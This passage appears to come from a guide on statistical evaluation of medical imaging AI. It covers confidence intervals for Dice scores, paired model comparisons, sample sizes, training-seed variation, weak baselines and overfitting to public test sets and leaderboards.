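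For classification, readers can compute the interval themselves from the score and the number of cases. For a mean Dice score they also need the standard deviation, s, of the scores across cases, because the margin is roughly 1.96 × s/√n, and many papers leave it out. Christodoulou and colleagues found a way to estimate it. Models with a high mean Dice score usually vary less from case to case, since there is little room left above the mean. Using 19 models on 10 tasks from an earlier competition, they fitted this curve, where D is the mean Dice score in percent:

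ln(s) = 2.0310 + 0.0726 D − 0.0008 D²

For a paper that reports a mean Dice score of 85% on 60 test cases, the curve gives a standard deviation of about 11 points and a standard error of 1.5. The 95% interval runs from about 82% to 88%. A competing method that scored 84% would fall well within that range.

The result is only approximate. The last coefficient in the published formula has a single significant digit, and at a Dice score of 85% the rounding alone could make s about 40% too large or 30% too small. Taking the coefficients from the code that Christodoulou and colleagues released, or fitting the curve again, is safer. They checked their estimates against 56 earlier competitions, and for test sets of more than 20 cases the median error in the interval's width was 0.0024. The interquartile range printed next to that median, 0.0097 to 0.0422, doesn't contain it, so at least one of the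 numbers must be wrong, and the typical error may be larger than 0.0024.

Christodoulou and colleagues could reconstruct intervals for 77 of the MICCAI papers. The median width was 0.03, while the median lead of the best method over the second best was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's mean lay inside the winner's interval. They argue that if a difference of 0.01 is worth reporting, so is an uncertainty three times as wide. This is a good argument for reporting the interval, but it doesn't prove that the leads arose by chance. Both methods normally run on the same cases and so share much of the chance variation in their scores, which means only a paired comparison can show which is better.

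### Errors that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval is calculated as if the test cases were drawn at random from the patients the reader cares about. If they all come from one hospital, adding more will narrow the interval around that hospital's score, but the model may still do much worse elsewhere. Similarly, if the test cases leaked into the training data, ten thousand of them will give a very narrow interval around a score that is too high. The interval also applies to only one trained model, so it doesn't include the variation from retraining, which was part of the variation Hou and colleagues found.

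The calculation also fails when a team reports only the best of several models. Suppose a team tests 20 models, all with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 500 cases, and reports the highest score. If the models' errors are independent, that score will average about 92.5%. The interval around 92.5% runs from 90.2% to 94.8%, which excludes the true accuracy. Similar models make similar errors, so the bias is smaller for them, but it remains.

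Varoquaux showed how large the effect can get when data are scarce. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every second scanning session, so that no method should have done better than 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, they scored between 44% and 52%. With only four sessions, the best variant scored 71%.

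## Testing whether one model beats another

Suppose a new model reads 91% of 4,000 test scans correctly and an older model reads 90% of the same scans correctly. The 95% intervals for their accuracy overlap, running from 90.1% to 91.9% for the new model and from 89.1% to 90.9% for the older one. The data may still be enough to tell the models apart, depending on how often the two disagree, which the intervals don't show.

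Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their margins. That standard is too strict even when the models are tested on different patients, because very good luck for one model rarely coincides with very bad luck for the other. It is stricter still when both are tested on the same scans, because the luck they share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Intervals that don't overlap therefore show a difference, but there may also be one when they overlap.

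### The paired standard error

A **paired comparison** matches the two models' results case by case. In the example, they might look like this:

| | Older model right | Older model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 3,460 | 180 |
| New model wrong | 140 | 220 |

Both models are right or both are wrong on 3,680 scans, so these scans don't affect the difference. The models disagree on the other 320, so the **disagreement rate**, d, is 320/4,000, or 8%.

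To find the standard error, we score each scan +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the older one is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain, g, which is (180 − 140)/4,000, or 0.01. The average of their squares is d, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average, or d − g², so the standard error of the gain is √((d − g²)/n). When the gain is small, g² is much smaller than d (here, 0.0001 against 0.08), so the standard error is roughly √(d/n).

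With 4,000 scans, the standard error is 0.45 points and the gain is 2.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 2.5% of the time. This probability is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. With the same gain and disagreement rate on only 500 scans, the standard error would be 1.26 points, the gain would be 0.8 standard errors, and the p-value would be more than 40%. If the calculation ignored the pairing, the gain would be only 1.5 standard errors even with 4,000 scans, and would not be statistically significant.

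McNemar's test gives the same answer from the two disagreement counts: (180 − 140)/√(180 + 140) = 2.2. People often switch to the exact version when there are few disagreements, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that this version is too cautious. With up to 100 cases, its false alarm rate was barely above 3% instead of 5%. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, came closer to 5%.

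For Dice scores, the standard error of the mean difference between two models is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences divided by √n, where n is the number of cases. For AUC, the bootstrap works if it scores both models on every resampled set of patients.

### How many cases a one-point gain needs

A measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. If the true gain were exactly that size, half of all tests would miss significance. For 80% of tests to reach it (80% power), the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. This gives g = 2.80√(d/n), where g is the true gain, d is the rate of disagreement between the models, and n is the number of test cases. Solving for n gives n = 7.85d/g², so detecting a one-point gain with 8% disagreement takes about 6,300 cases.

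| Test cases | Standard error | One-point gain, in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.26 points | 0.8 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 61% |
| 6,300 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 80% |

With 500 cases, a measured gain is significant only if it is about 2.5 points or more. If the true gain is one point, any significant result in the new model's favour will therefore overstate it by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

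Few papers give the disagreement rate, but the two models' accuracies put limits on it. It is at least as large as the gain. If the models' errors are unrelated, it is a + b − 2ab, where a and b are the accuracies, and *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses this as the upper limit. For accuracies of 91% and 90%, the limits are 1% and 17.2%, and the number of cases needed ranges from about 800 to 13,500. A pilot on a few hundred shared cases would narrow that range a lot.

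A paired comparison usually needs about half as many cases as an unpaired one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same questions, and found that an unpaired formula gave a sample size a median of 2.15 times as large as the paired formula did. Kotawala also warns about common sample-size calculators such as G*Power, which return the number of cases per group for an unpaired comparison. Users who multiply that number by one minus the correlation between the models get half the number of cases they need. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this calculation gives 515 cases, while the correct formula gives 1,028.

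In a worked example from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a fracture detection program has an accuracy of 95% and a radiologist 90%. Comparing them takes 438 patients if both read the same X-rays, or 435 in each of two groups if they read different ones. The 438 corresponds to a disagreement rate of 14%, which is the rate expected if their errors are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same subtle fractures, fewer patients would be enough.

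### The claims in 347 conference papers

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated how many published claims of superiority rest on leads that chance could explain. They added 126 classification papers to the 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023 that the group had already reviewed for confidence intervals, for a total of 347. More than 80% of the papers of each type claimed to beat existing methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for significance. Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01 in both accuracy and Dice score.

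For each paper with enough information, they calculated the probability that the runner-up was really as good as the winner or better, given the reported scores. The calculation is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the results. Christodoulou and colleagues chose priors that carry almost no information. For classification, they drew many sets of plausible true rates for the four cells of a table like the one above, and counted how often the runner-up came out level or ahead. In the running example, this probability is about 22% with 500 cases and just over 1% with 4,000. For segmentation, the calculation reduces to the tail of a t distribution at

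−√n × (lead) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' Dice scores across cases and r is the correlation between those scores. With a lead of 0.01 on 62 cases, standard deviations of 0.11 and a correlation of 0.67, the probability is about 19%.

The papers didn't report to what extent the compared models succeeded on the same cases, which Christodoulou and colleagues call model congruence. In classification, it is the share of cases that both models get right, and in segmentation, it is the correlation r. Higher congruence means less chance error in the difference between the models' scores. Without case-by-case results, Christodoulou and colleagues had to take congruence values from other data. They used five types of model on 12 tasks for classification and, for segmentation, the same competition results that they had used for their standard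 deviation curve. The median congruence was 0.67 for both.

With these values, the probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of 43 classification papers and 53% of 131 segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

These percentages are shares of papers at risk of making a false claim, not shares of papers that made one. The 86%, for example, includes claims with only a 6% probability of being false. The results still allow a rough estimate of how many claims are false. The probability that a claim is false can't exceed 50%, because the winning model did score higher. If that probability is between 30% and 50% for 58% of the classification papers, between 5% and 30% for another 28%, and below 5% for the rest, about 19% to 38% of the claims should be false. For segmentation, the same calculation gives about 9% to 23%.

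As a sensitivity analysis, Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the calculation with congruence at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the borrowed data (0.47 and 0.83 for classification, 0.44 and 0.82 for segmentation), and report that their conclusions held. They also varied the standard deviations they had estimated with the curve.

For accurate classifiers, though, this analysis tests a narrower range of congruence values than it appears to. Two models with accuracies of 91% and 90% must both be right on at least 81% of cases, so a congruence of 0.67 is impossible. Christodoulou and colleagues replaced impossible values with the nearest possible one, here 0.81. At that value, at least one model is right on every scan, and the models disagree on 19% of scans, the maximum possible. When the two accuracies average more than 91.5%, all three congruence values are too low, and the analysis replaces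 them all with the same value. Real models often fail on the same hard scans, so the method probably overstates the risk for accurate classifiers. When both models score below 67%, the median setting instead understates the risk, because it assumes as little disagreement as possible.

The main conclusion holds despite this problem. A gain of 0.01 on 500 images has less than a 5% probability of being false only if the models disagree on fewer than about 2% of cases, which is unusual for two different methods. The calculation also omits tuning to the test set and data leakage, both of which would make false claims more common.

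Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that an observed lead of 0.01 is fairly secure only if the test set is at least 8 times the median size for classification (4,000 images) or 10 times for segmentation (about 620). Having an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01 generally takes more cases. Reviewers can enter a paper's figures into *Claims Reloaded*, an online tool from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), and researchers can upload case-by-case scores.

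### Retraining can change the order

Training a model involves random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the scans. A **random seed** is a number that determines these choices, so developers who change only the seed get a different model.

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) retrained published systems for detecting prostate cancer, pancreatic cancer and malignant lung nodules 7 to 10 times each on the same data (*Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*). The best and worst copies of a system differed in AUC by 1.7 to 3.8 points, even though each copy was already an average of 5 to 20 networks. When they compared the copies with a paired bootstrap, 15% of the comparisons had a p-value below 5%, three times the share expected from chance variation in the test cases alone.

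The bootstrap result may have been correct for those copies, since one trained model can really be better than another for patients like the ones in the test. But the difference shouldn't be credited to the method, which was the same each time. A hospital choosing between two products is comparing two trained models, and a paired test on enough suitable cases can support a claim that one is better. A claim in a paper that a new type of layer improves segmentation is about a method, which other people will retrain on their own data, so testing it requires several training runs of each method.

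Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained a chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. On a test set of 792 images, the AUC varied less between runs than the ordinary confidence interval for a single run would suggest, and they concluded that the usual tests could still compare models. But that interval is wide mainly because it reflects chance in which patients are in the test set, and a paired comparison removes much of that effect. Variation between runs can therefore be small compared with the interval for one score and still be large compared with a paired difference, which is what Bosma and colleagues tested directly. Predictions for individual patients were less stable than the AUC. One X-ray's predicted risk of pneumonia ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile, depending on the run.

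Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added this variation to the calculation by Christodoulou and colleagues. For segmentation, they add the variance between seeds for both methods to the paired variance:

total variance = paired variance + (seed variance of method 1) + (seed variance of method 2)

If the standard deviation between seeds is one point for each method, the total standard error is at least √2, or about 1.4, points, however many patients the test includes. By the same formula, the one-point gain on 4,000 scans is only 0.7 standard errors, down from 2.2. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that with this much variation, only differences of more than about 3 points are reliable.

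That threshold is probably too high for large test sets, as they acknowledge. Their one-point figure comes from test sets of fewer than 200 cases, where part of the variation between seeds is luck on particular cases. In the chest X-ray study, about 95% of the runs typically fell within a range 0.032 wide on 792 images, but 0.012 wide on 22,433 images.

Averaging k runs divides the seed variance by k. The number of runs also limits how small a test's p-value can be. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) compared small changes to models outside medicine using three matched seeds, and never found a significant difference. A permutation test on three paired differences compares the observed result with the results from all eight ways of assigning plus and minus signs to those differences. Its smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/8, or 25%, so the study couldn't have found a significant difference.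 With six matched seeds, the smallest is 2/64, or about 3%.

Some teams use simpler rules:

- *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) proposes disregarding any difference smaller than about twice the standard deviation between seeds, even if a bootstrap calls it significant. Two of its own runs, identical except for the seed, had false-positive rates of 4.15% and 2.82% on clean slides, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.
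- *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a rule in advance for new ways of combining models. The average gain had to exceed the variation between seeds and be positive for all three seeds. Neither new method passed. They averaged 90.75% and 91.16%, against 91.26% for a simple equal vote.

Competition rankings are usually based on one trained entry per team. The top three scores in PI-CAI, a prostate MRI competition, were 0.757, 0.752 and 0.752. Bosma and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.013 between runs on a similar task, and estimated that if every team retrained its method, the winner would come first again only 38% of the time.

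### Gains too small to matter

With enough cases, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If two models disagree on 8% of 100,000 scans, a gain of 0.2 points is 2.2 standard errors. That is two more correct readings per 1,000 patients, and its value depends on which readings they are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 screened patients have cancer, and a new model clears 12 more healthy patients than the old one but misses 2 more cancers. The new model's accuracy is one point higher even though its sensitivity is 10 points lower.

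A **superiority margin** is the smallest gain worth having, and researchers should fix it before the test. The new model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above the margin. In the example with 4,000 scans, the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points, which excludes zero but isn't entirely above a margin of half a point. The sample-size formula for such a test uses the expected gain minus the margin in place of g. If the true gain is one point and the margin is half a point, the test needs about 25,000 cases at 8% disagreement, four times as many as without a margin.

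Clinicians have to choose the margin by weighing the consequences of each kind of error, which no statistic measures. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) found that with 200 shared test cases, even tiny differences had p-values below 0.01, so it also reports an effect size, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The effect size shows how consistent a gain is across patients, but a perfectly consistent gain can still be too small for any radiologist to notice. *Rethinking Diffusion Segmentation* (2026) bases its margin on the variation between training seeds, which helps avoid mistaking noise for a gain but is unrelated to patient benefit.

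Pilot results are also a poor basis for choosing the margin. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* used an 18-point lead among 30 pilot patients as the smallest clinically significant difference, and planned for at least 156 patients. But the specialised model alone was right for 7 of the 30 pilot patients and the general-purpose model alone for 4, a lead of 10 points. Detecting a 10-point lead would take about 440 patients, with the same adjustment for six comparisons.

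### Weak baselines

A new model can beat an older one by a large, statistically significant and reproducible margin for reasons unrelated to its new idea. This happens when the older model, called the baseline, is poorly tuned or lacks some other advantage that the new model has. A larger test set doesn't fix the problem, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the unfair difference.

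In *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024), Isensee, Wald and colleagues reran 3D segmentation methods on six datasets with the same limit on graphics memory. Their main baseline was nnU-Net, a 2018 program that automatically adapts the standard segmentation network, U-Net, to each dataset. Most of the newer methods did not beat it.

One of the newer methods was U-Mamba, which adds Mamba layers, a component designed to relate distant parts of an image. Isensee and colleagues also trained the same network with those layers switched off, a comparison that the original U-Mamba paper lacked. These are the Dice scores in percent:

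| Dataset | Original nnU-Net | U-Mamba | U-Mamba's network without Mamba layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 83.08 | 83.51 | 83.69 |
| ACDC (heart) | 91.54 | 91.79 | 91.89 |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 80.09 | 80.40 | 80.57 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 91.24 | 91.26 | 91.26 |
| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 86.04 | 86.22 | 85.98 |
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 88.64 | 89.13 | 89.04 |

U-Mamba beats the original nnU-Net on all six datasets. Against its own network without the Mamba layers, it wins on two, ties on one and loses on three. Isensee and colleagues attribute the gain over nnU-Net to the residual connections in U-Mamba's network, which the original nnU-Net lacks.

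Software settings can affect a score far more than the design of the network. SwinUNETR, another newer design, scored 81.27 on the kidney dataset, KiTS, inside nnU-Net's framework and 52.82 inside a rival framework, Auto3DSeg. Some new designs did improve on the original nnU-Net. MedNeXt beat it on every dataset, but took 68 hours to train instead of 9. Against a larger nnU-Net that trained for 66 hours, MedNeXt won on four datasets and lost on KiTS and AMOS, two of the three that Isensee and colleagues consider best at separating methods. Their group develops nnU-Net and ran most of the rival methods inside it, so results from independent groups deserve extra weight.

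In *U-Bench*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained 100 variants of U-Net on 20 datasets of 2D images, using each variant's official code and settings, and compared them with the plain U-Net by paired t-tests. More than 80% of the variants showed no significant gain on test images from the same datasets. The tests may have missed some real gains. Significant gains were more common among variants that beat U-Net on eight further datasets.

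Readers can check a baseline without rerunning it. Its score should be close to what its developers or an independent benchmark reported on the same data. Both models should have had the same training data, pretraining, computing budget and number of averaged networks, and similar effort in tuning. The most informative comparison is between the new model and the same model with only the new component removed, and a paper that credits that component with the gain should include this comparison.

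## Checking whether models were tuned to the test set

A paired comparison is valid only if the developers chose both models before seeing any test scores. If they chose the new model by its test score, part of its lead is luck. A larger lead or a smaller p-value doesn't remove this problem, so the reader needs to know how the developers chose the model.

### How repeated scoring inflates a result

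Suppose a developer has a model with a true accuracy of 90% and can see its score on 200 public cases.

1. The developer makes a change that has no real effect, such as a new random seed. The new version gets a few different cases right, so its score moves up or down by chance.
2. If the score went up, the developer keeps the new version. If it went down, the developer goes back to the old one.
3. The next change starts from the version with the better score and may preserve many of its lucky answers.

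After many rounds, the public score is well above 90% while accuracy on new patients is still 90%, an effect called adaptive overfitting. Selection also tends to keep changes that really help, so a heavily tuned model may be better than the first version, but by less than its public score suggests.

### The best of 100 equal models

The calculation is simplest when the developer fixes all the versions in advance, scores each once and reports the best. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If every version has a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 2.1 points on 200 cases and 0.42 points on 5,000. If the versions' errors are also independent, the best of 100 scores will be about 5.3 points too high on average on 200 cases and about 1.1 on 5,000. The exact binomial figure for 200 cases is 4.9, because scores this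 close to 100% have less room above them than below. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of versions, from 1.5 for 10 to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

Real models share many of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller. Luck shared by all the versions moves their scores together, so the developer can't gain from it by picking the best one. If r is the correlation between two models' successes on the same case, a fraction 1 − r of the variance in each model's score is specific to that model. For equally accurate models, the standard deviation of this part is √(d/(2n)), where d is the disagreement rate and n is the number of cases. The expected inflation for the best of 100 models is 2.5 times this standard deviation.

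| Disagreement between any two of the 100 models | Inflation on 200 cases | Inflation on 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (independent errors) | 5.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 8% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers built for ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. By the formula above, this similarity reduces the inflation by more than a third. Models from an automated search on a smaller photograph benchmark were 96.8% accurate and agreed in this way on 97.5% of images, which gives about the same reduction. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also found that models with similar architectures tend to make similar errors.

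A developer who learns from each score can inflate the public score more than one who only picks the best submission. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an extreme case in *The Ladder*. A contestant submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission matches the labels used for the public score slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 such labels and 400 random submissions, the combined entry would score about 57%, while the best single submission would score about 52%. Both would score about 50% on private cases. Honest developers do a milder version of this when they average the models that did best on the leaderboard.

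### Tuning by watching cross-validation

Researchers can also tune a method to the test data without a leaderboard. Cross-validation tests every case with a model that didn't train on it. But if a researcher sees the average score, changes the method and runs the procedure again, the results on all the cases have influenced the new method. The whole dataset has then been used for tuning, so the new average is less trustworthy than it looks.

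Powell, Hosseini and colleagues, in *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, showed this with recordings of electrical brain activity from 24 people. They shuffled the labels at random, so there was nothing to learn and the true AUC was 0.5. They also set aside some of the data in a "lock box" and did not use it for tuning.

In their first experiment, they compared 40 standard settings by cross-validation and chose the best. Over 1,000 repetitions, the chosen setting's AUC averaged 0.516 on the tuning data and 0.500 in the lock box. The second experiment was more like a long research project. A program adjusted the weights of 64 frequency bands over 400 rounds, each time keeping the best of ten candidates and varying it at random. In 16 runs, all the final cross-validation scores were statistically significant, but only one lock-box score was, which is about what chance would give.

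*Learning from few examples* (2022) trained models to tell a person's sex from retinal photographs. Five of them had AUCs of about 0.81 on the validation data but a median AUC of 0.68 on the test data. The study attributes this gap to overfitting to the validation set. Two other groups of models had gaps of only about 0.04.

Researchers can avoid tuning to the test set by doing all tuning inside the training part of each cross-validation round, which is called nested cross-validation, or by keeping some data in a "lock box" and testing on it only once. Readers often can't tell whether they did either, because papers seldom describe the versions the researchers tried and dropped.

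### What 120 Kaggle competitions showed

The largest study of overfitting to test sets in practice found less of it than the theory allows. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They estimated each model's overfitting from the difference between its public and private scores. Their most detailed results come from the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, which they examined at three levels.

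The researchers plotted private accuracy against public accuracy for all submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the fitted line was close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The exception was the robot competition with the non-random split. If a whole field were overfitting, later submissions would keep gaining on the public cases but stop gaining on the private ones.

Overfitting should be easiest to see in the top 10% of entries by public score, because these have had the most selection. In the four competitions with the most submissions, these entries' private scores deviated from their public scores by about one point at most. Of the two competitions with a visible deviation, one had lower private scores than public ones, and the other had higher private scores, which overfitting can't explain.

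For each submission, the researchers calculated a p-value, which is the probability that a random division of the test set would produce a public-private gap at least as large as the real one, given the submission's total number of mistakes. Without overfitting, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most of the four largest competitions had too many small ones. The p-values were smallest for the top 10% of submissions and largest for teams' first submissions, as one would expect if tuning had some effect.

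The third result doesn't contradict the other two, because a large test set makes tiny gaps detectable. One of the four competitions had almost 200,000 test cases and accuracies around 55%, so the standard error of the public-private difference was 0.24 points. A one-point gap is about four standard errors but still a small error in the score. The calculation also treats each submission as if it had its own random split, but they all share one. If that split favours one type of model, many similar submissions will all have small p-values.

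Across the 34 competitions, most average differences were between −2 and +2 points, centred on zero. Five competitions had larger positive differences. One was the robot competition, and another had about 4,000 test recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public test set of 90 cases, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of the five as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They conclude that tuning to the test set is seldom a serious danger in ordinary machine learning. They suggest using a test set of at least 10,000 cases as protection, but call for broader study before anyone relies on that figure.

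### Whether test-set size explains the medical results

The competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers most resemble medical imaging, where a few hundred test cases are common and several images often come from one patient. Their reassuring conclusion therefore applies mainly to large test sets. Varoquaux and Cheplygina read the Kaggle study as showing that overfitting matters less with "at least several thousands" of test cases. In one of their own eight medical contests, the drop from public to private scores was larger than the winner gap.

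In the best-of-many calculation, inflation is proportional to 1/√n, so it is about seven times as large with 200 cases as with 10,000. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the gain being judged. For the best of 100 equal models with 8% disagreement, the inflation is 0.5 points on 10,000 cases and 0.9 on 3,000. The larger set is adequate for judging a gain of three points, but neither is adequate for a gain of half a point.

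Small test sets don't always lead to visible overfitting. The schizophrenia and lung cancer contests had public test sets of only 30 and 198 cases, yet in both, the differences between public and private scores were centred near zero. But these contests can't show how much tuning took place, because their public scores are very noisy. In the schizophrenia contest, the standard error of one model's public-private difference is about 10 points. If the entries' chance differences were as correlated as those of the ImageNet classifiers, the average difference across all entries would still vary by about 8 points by chance. Tuning could therefore have inflated every public score by three points without being detectable.

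### The largest gaps on Kaggle

Bönisch and Losaria, in their 2025 review of Kaggle's history, report that public and private scores differ by 5–10% on average, and take this as a sign that models generalise well. For each competition, they averaged the absolute differences between public and private scores and divided by the range of public scores. If public scores run from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of 0.03 counts as 7.5%. One broken submission scoring 0.10 would widen the range and reduce that figure to less than 4%. The leading entries may all lie within 0.02 of each other, so a change of 0.03 could reverse their ranking. Because the differences are absolute, the average also includes chance differences in both directions, so it does not measure how much developers overfitted.

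The three competitions with the most notable gaps had different causes:

- In **Optiver**, contestants predicted the closing prices of hundreds of stocks. Public scores approached perfection while private scores improved only slightly. The private scores came from real market data collected after the deadline, so the gap combines tuning with a change of period.
- In **M5 Forecasting**, contestants predicted sales at Walmart. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. This improved their public scores because it matched the short-term trend in the public period, and the teams expected it to keep working because sales had risen in June in earlier years. In June 2016 the expected rise didn't come. Some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, and others rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.
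- In the **RSNA-MICCAI brain tumour** competition, contestants tried to predict a genetic feature of a tumour from MRI scans. Only about 310 samples were available, and the scores were hardly distinguishable from random guessing. When no model has learned much, the order on either leaderboard is mostly luck.

M5 is the clearest case of tuning, but the damage depended on dataset shift. If the organisers had split the sales data at random, the multiplier would probably have helped on both the public and private parts.

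### Leaderboards that reveal less

Organisers can limit tuning by giving developers less information about the public test set. Each way of doing this makes the developers' work harder.

**Submission limits** are the simplest safeguard. In the best-of-many calculation with independent errors and 200 cases, cutting the number of models from 100 to 10 reduces the inflation only from 5.3 to 3.3 points. Limits work better against the majority-vote attack, whose effect grows with the square root of the number of submissions. However, they also give developers fewer chances to catch a mistake in their code or test an unusual idea.

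**Coarser scores** stop contestants from working out labels from the last decimal places, which happened in the Data Science Bowl. They are less effective against tuning, because the mathematical argument behind the majority-vote attack still holds when the displayed scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 cases and 7 points for 200. Rounding that coarsely would also hide most real improvements.

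**The Ladder** is an algorithm that Blum and Hardt designed to show a new score only when a team has clearly improved. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

1. Compute the new submission's score on the public test set without showing it.
2. Compare it with the team's best score on display.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, such as one point, display it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
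4. Otherwise, display the old score again.

With a step of one point, the displayed score can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. The team therefore can't collect the thousands of small hints required for tuning.

A suitable step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each case, and requires a lead of more than one standard error of the paired difference. When they simulated the majority-vote attack on 4,000 public labels, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay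 shows that the Ladder does little harm to a normal contest, but not that it would have improved one.

Developers lose the most feedback when the test set is small. With 200 cases and 8% disagreement, the standard error is 2 points. A team whose model has really improved by one point will see no change about 70% of the time. In those cases, it won't learn whether the new model was slightly better or much worse.

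**The reusable holdout** addresses the same problem for researchers working on their own data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues place a program between the researcher and the held-out cases. The researcher submits a model, and the program compares the model's average result on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program only confirms this. If they are far apart, it returns a score with random noise added. The program can give a very large number of confirmations, but its answers stay reliable only if the researcher overfits a limited number of times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points to this limit and proposes giving only yes-or-no answers.

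This protection makes the scores noisier and requires a lot of held-out data. In imaging, a deep network may also score nearly 100% on its own training scans, so the two averages would almost always be far apart. The comparison would be more useful with a separate tuning set in place of the training scans.

Medical test sets are usually too small for the mathematical guarantees of either method. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), from the University of California, San Francisco and the US Food and Drug Administration, therefore reveal only whether each modification passes a significance test. To show the danger of uncorrected testing, they simulated a developer who proposed 50 modifications to a model that was already the best possible, deliberately searching for changes that suited the 100 cases used to test every modification.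 With an uncorrected test at the 10% level, the procedure approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. By the end, it indicated a gain in AUC of at least 0.02, although the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

A correction has to allow for every sequence of answers the developer might receive. With 15 rounds of testing, there are 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 10% error rate by that number, which makes approval very hard. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly helpful modifications, it led to two approvals on average. Feng and colleagues got up to 5.5 with methods that pass on the unused error allowance after each approval and take the similarity of the models into account. Developers still get no score or p-value, so they can't tell whether a rejected modification came close to approval or was a bad idea.

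### Signs of tuning that a reader can look for

A paper should state how many versions of the model the team tried and what data it used to choose among them, so that readers can estimate how much of the gain selection could have produced. Suppose a team chose the best of 100 versions on 500 test images and reports a gain of one point over an older model, and the versions disagree with each other and with the older model on 8% of images. Selection alone would produce an average gain of 2.5 × √(0.08/1,000), or 2.2 points, so the result is no evidence of improvement. If the team chose its final version on separate tuning data and scored it once on the test set, selection doesn't inflate the test score. A leaderboard's submission count gives only a lower limit on the number of versions, because teams also try many on their own data.

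If a team's public scores rise while its private scores stay flat, the team may have tuned its models to the public test set. After a competition closes, readers can plot each team's public and private scores in order of submission. The change in the gap between the two scores from a team's first submission to its last is more informative than the final gap, because it removes any difference in difficulty between the test sets that affects both submissions equally. If the cases were split randomly, a gap that widens across many teams suggests tuning. If the private cases come from a later period or another source, as in the Optiver competition, dataset shift can produce the same pattern.

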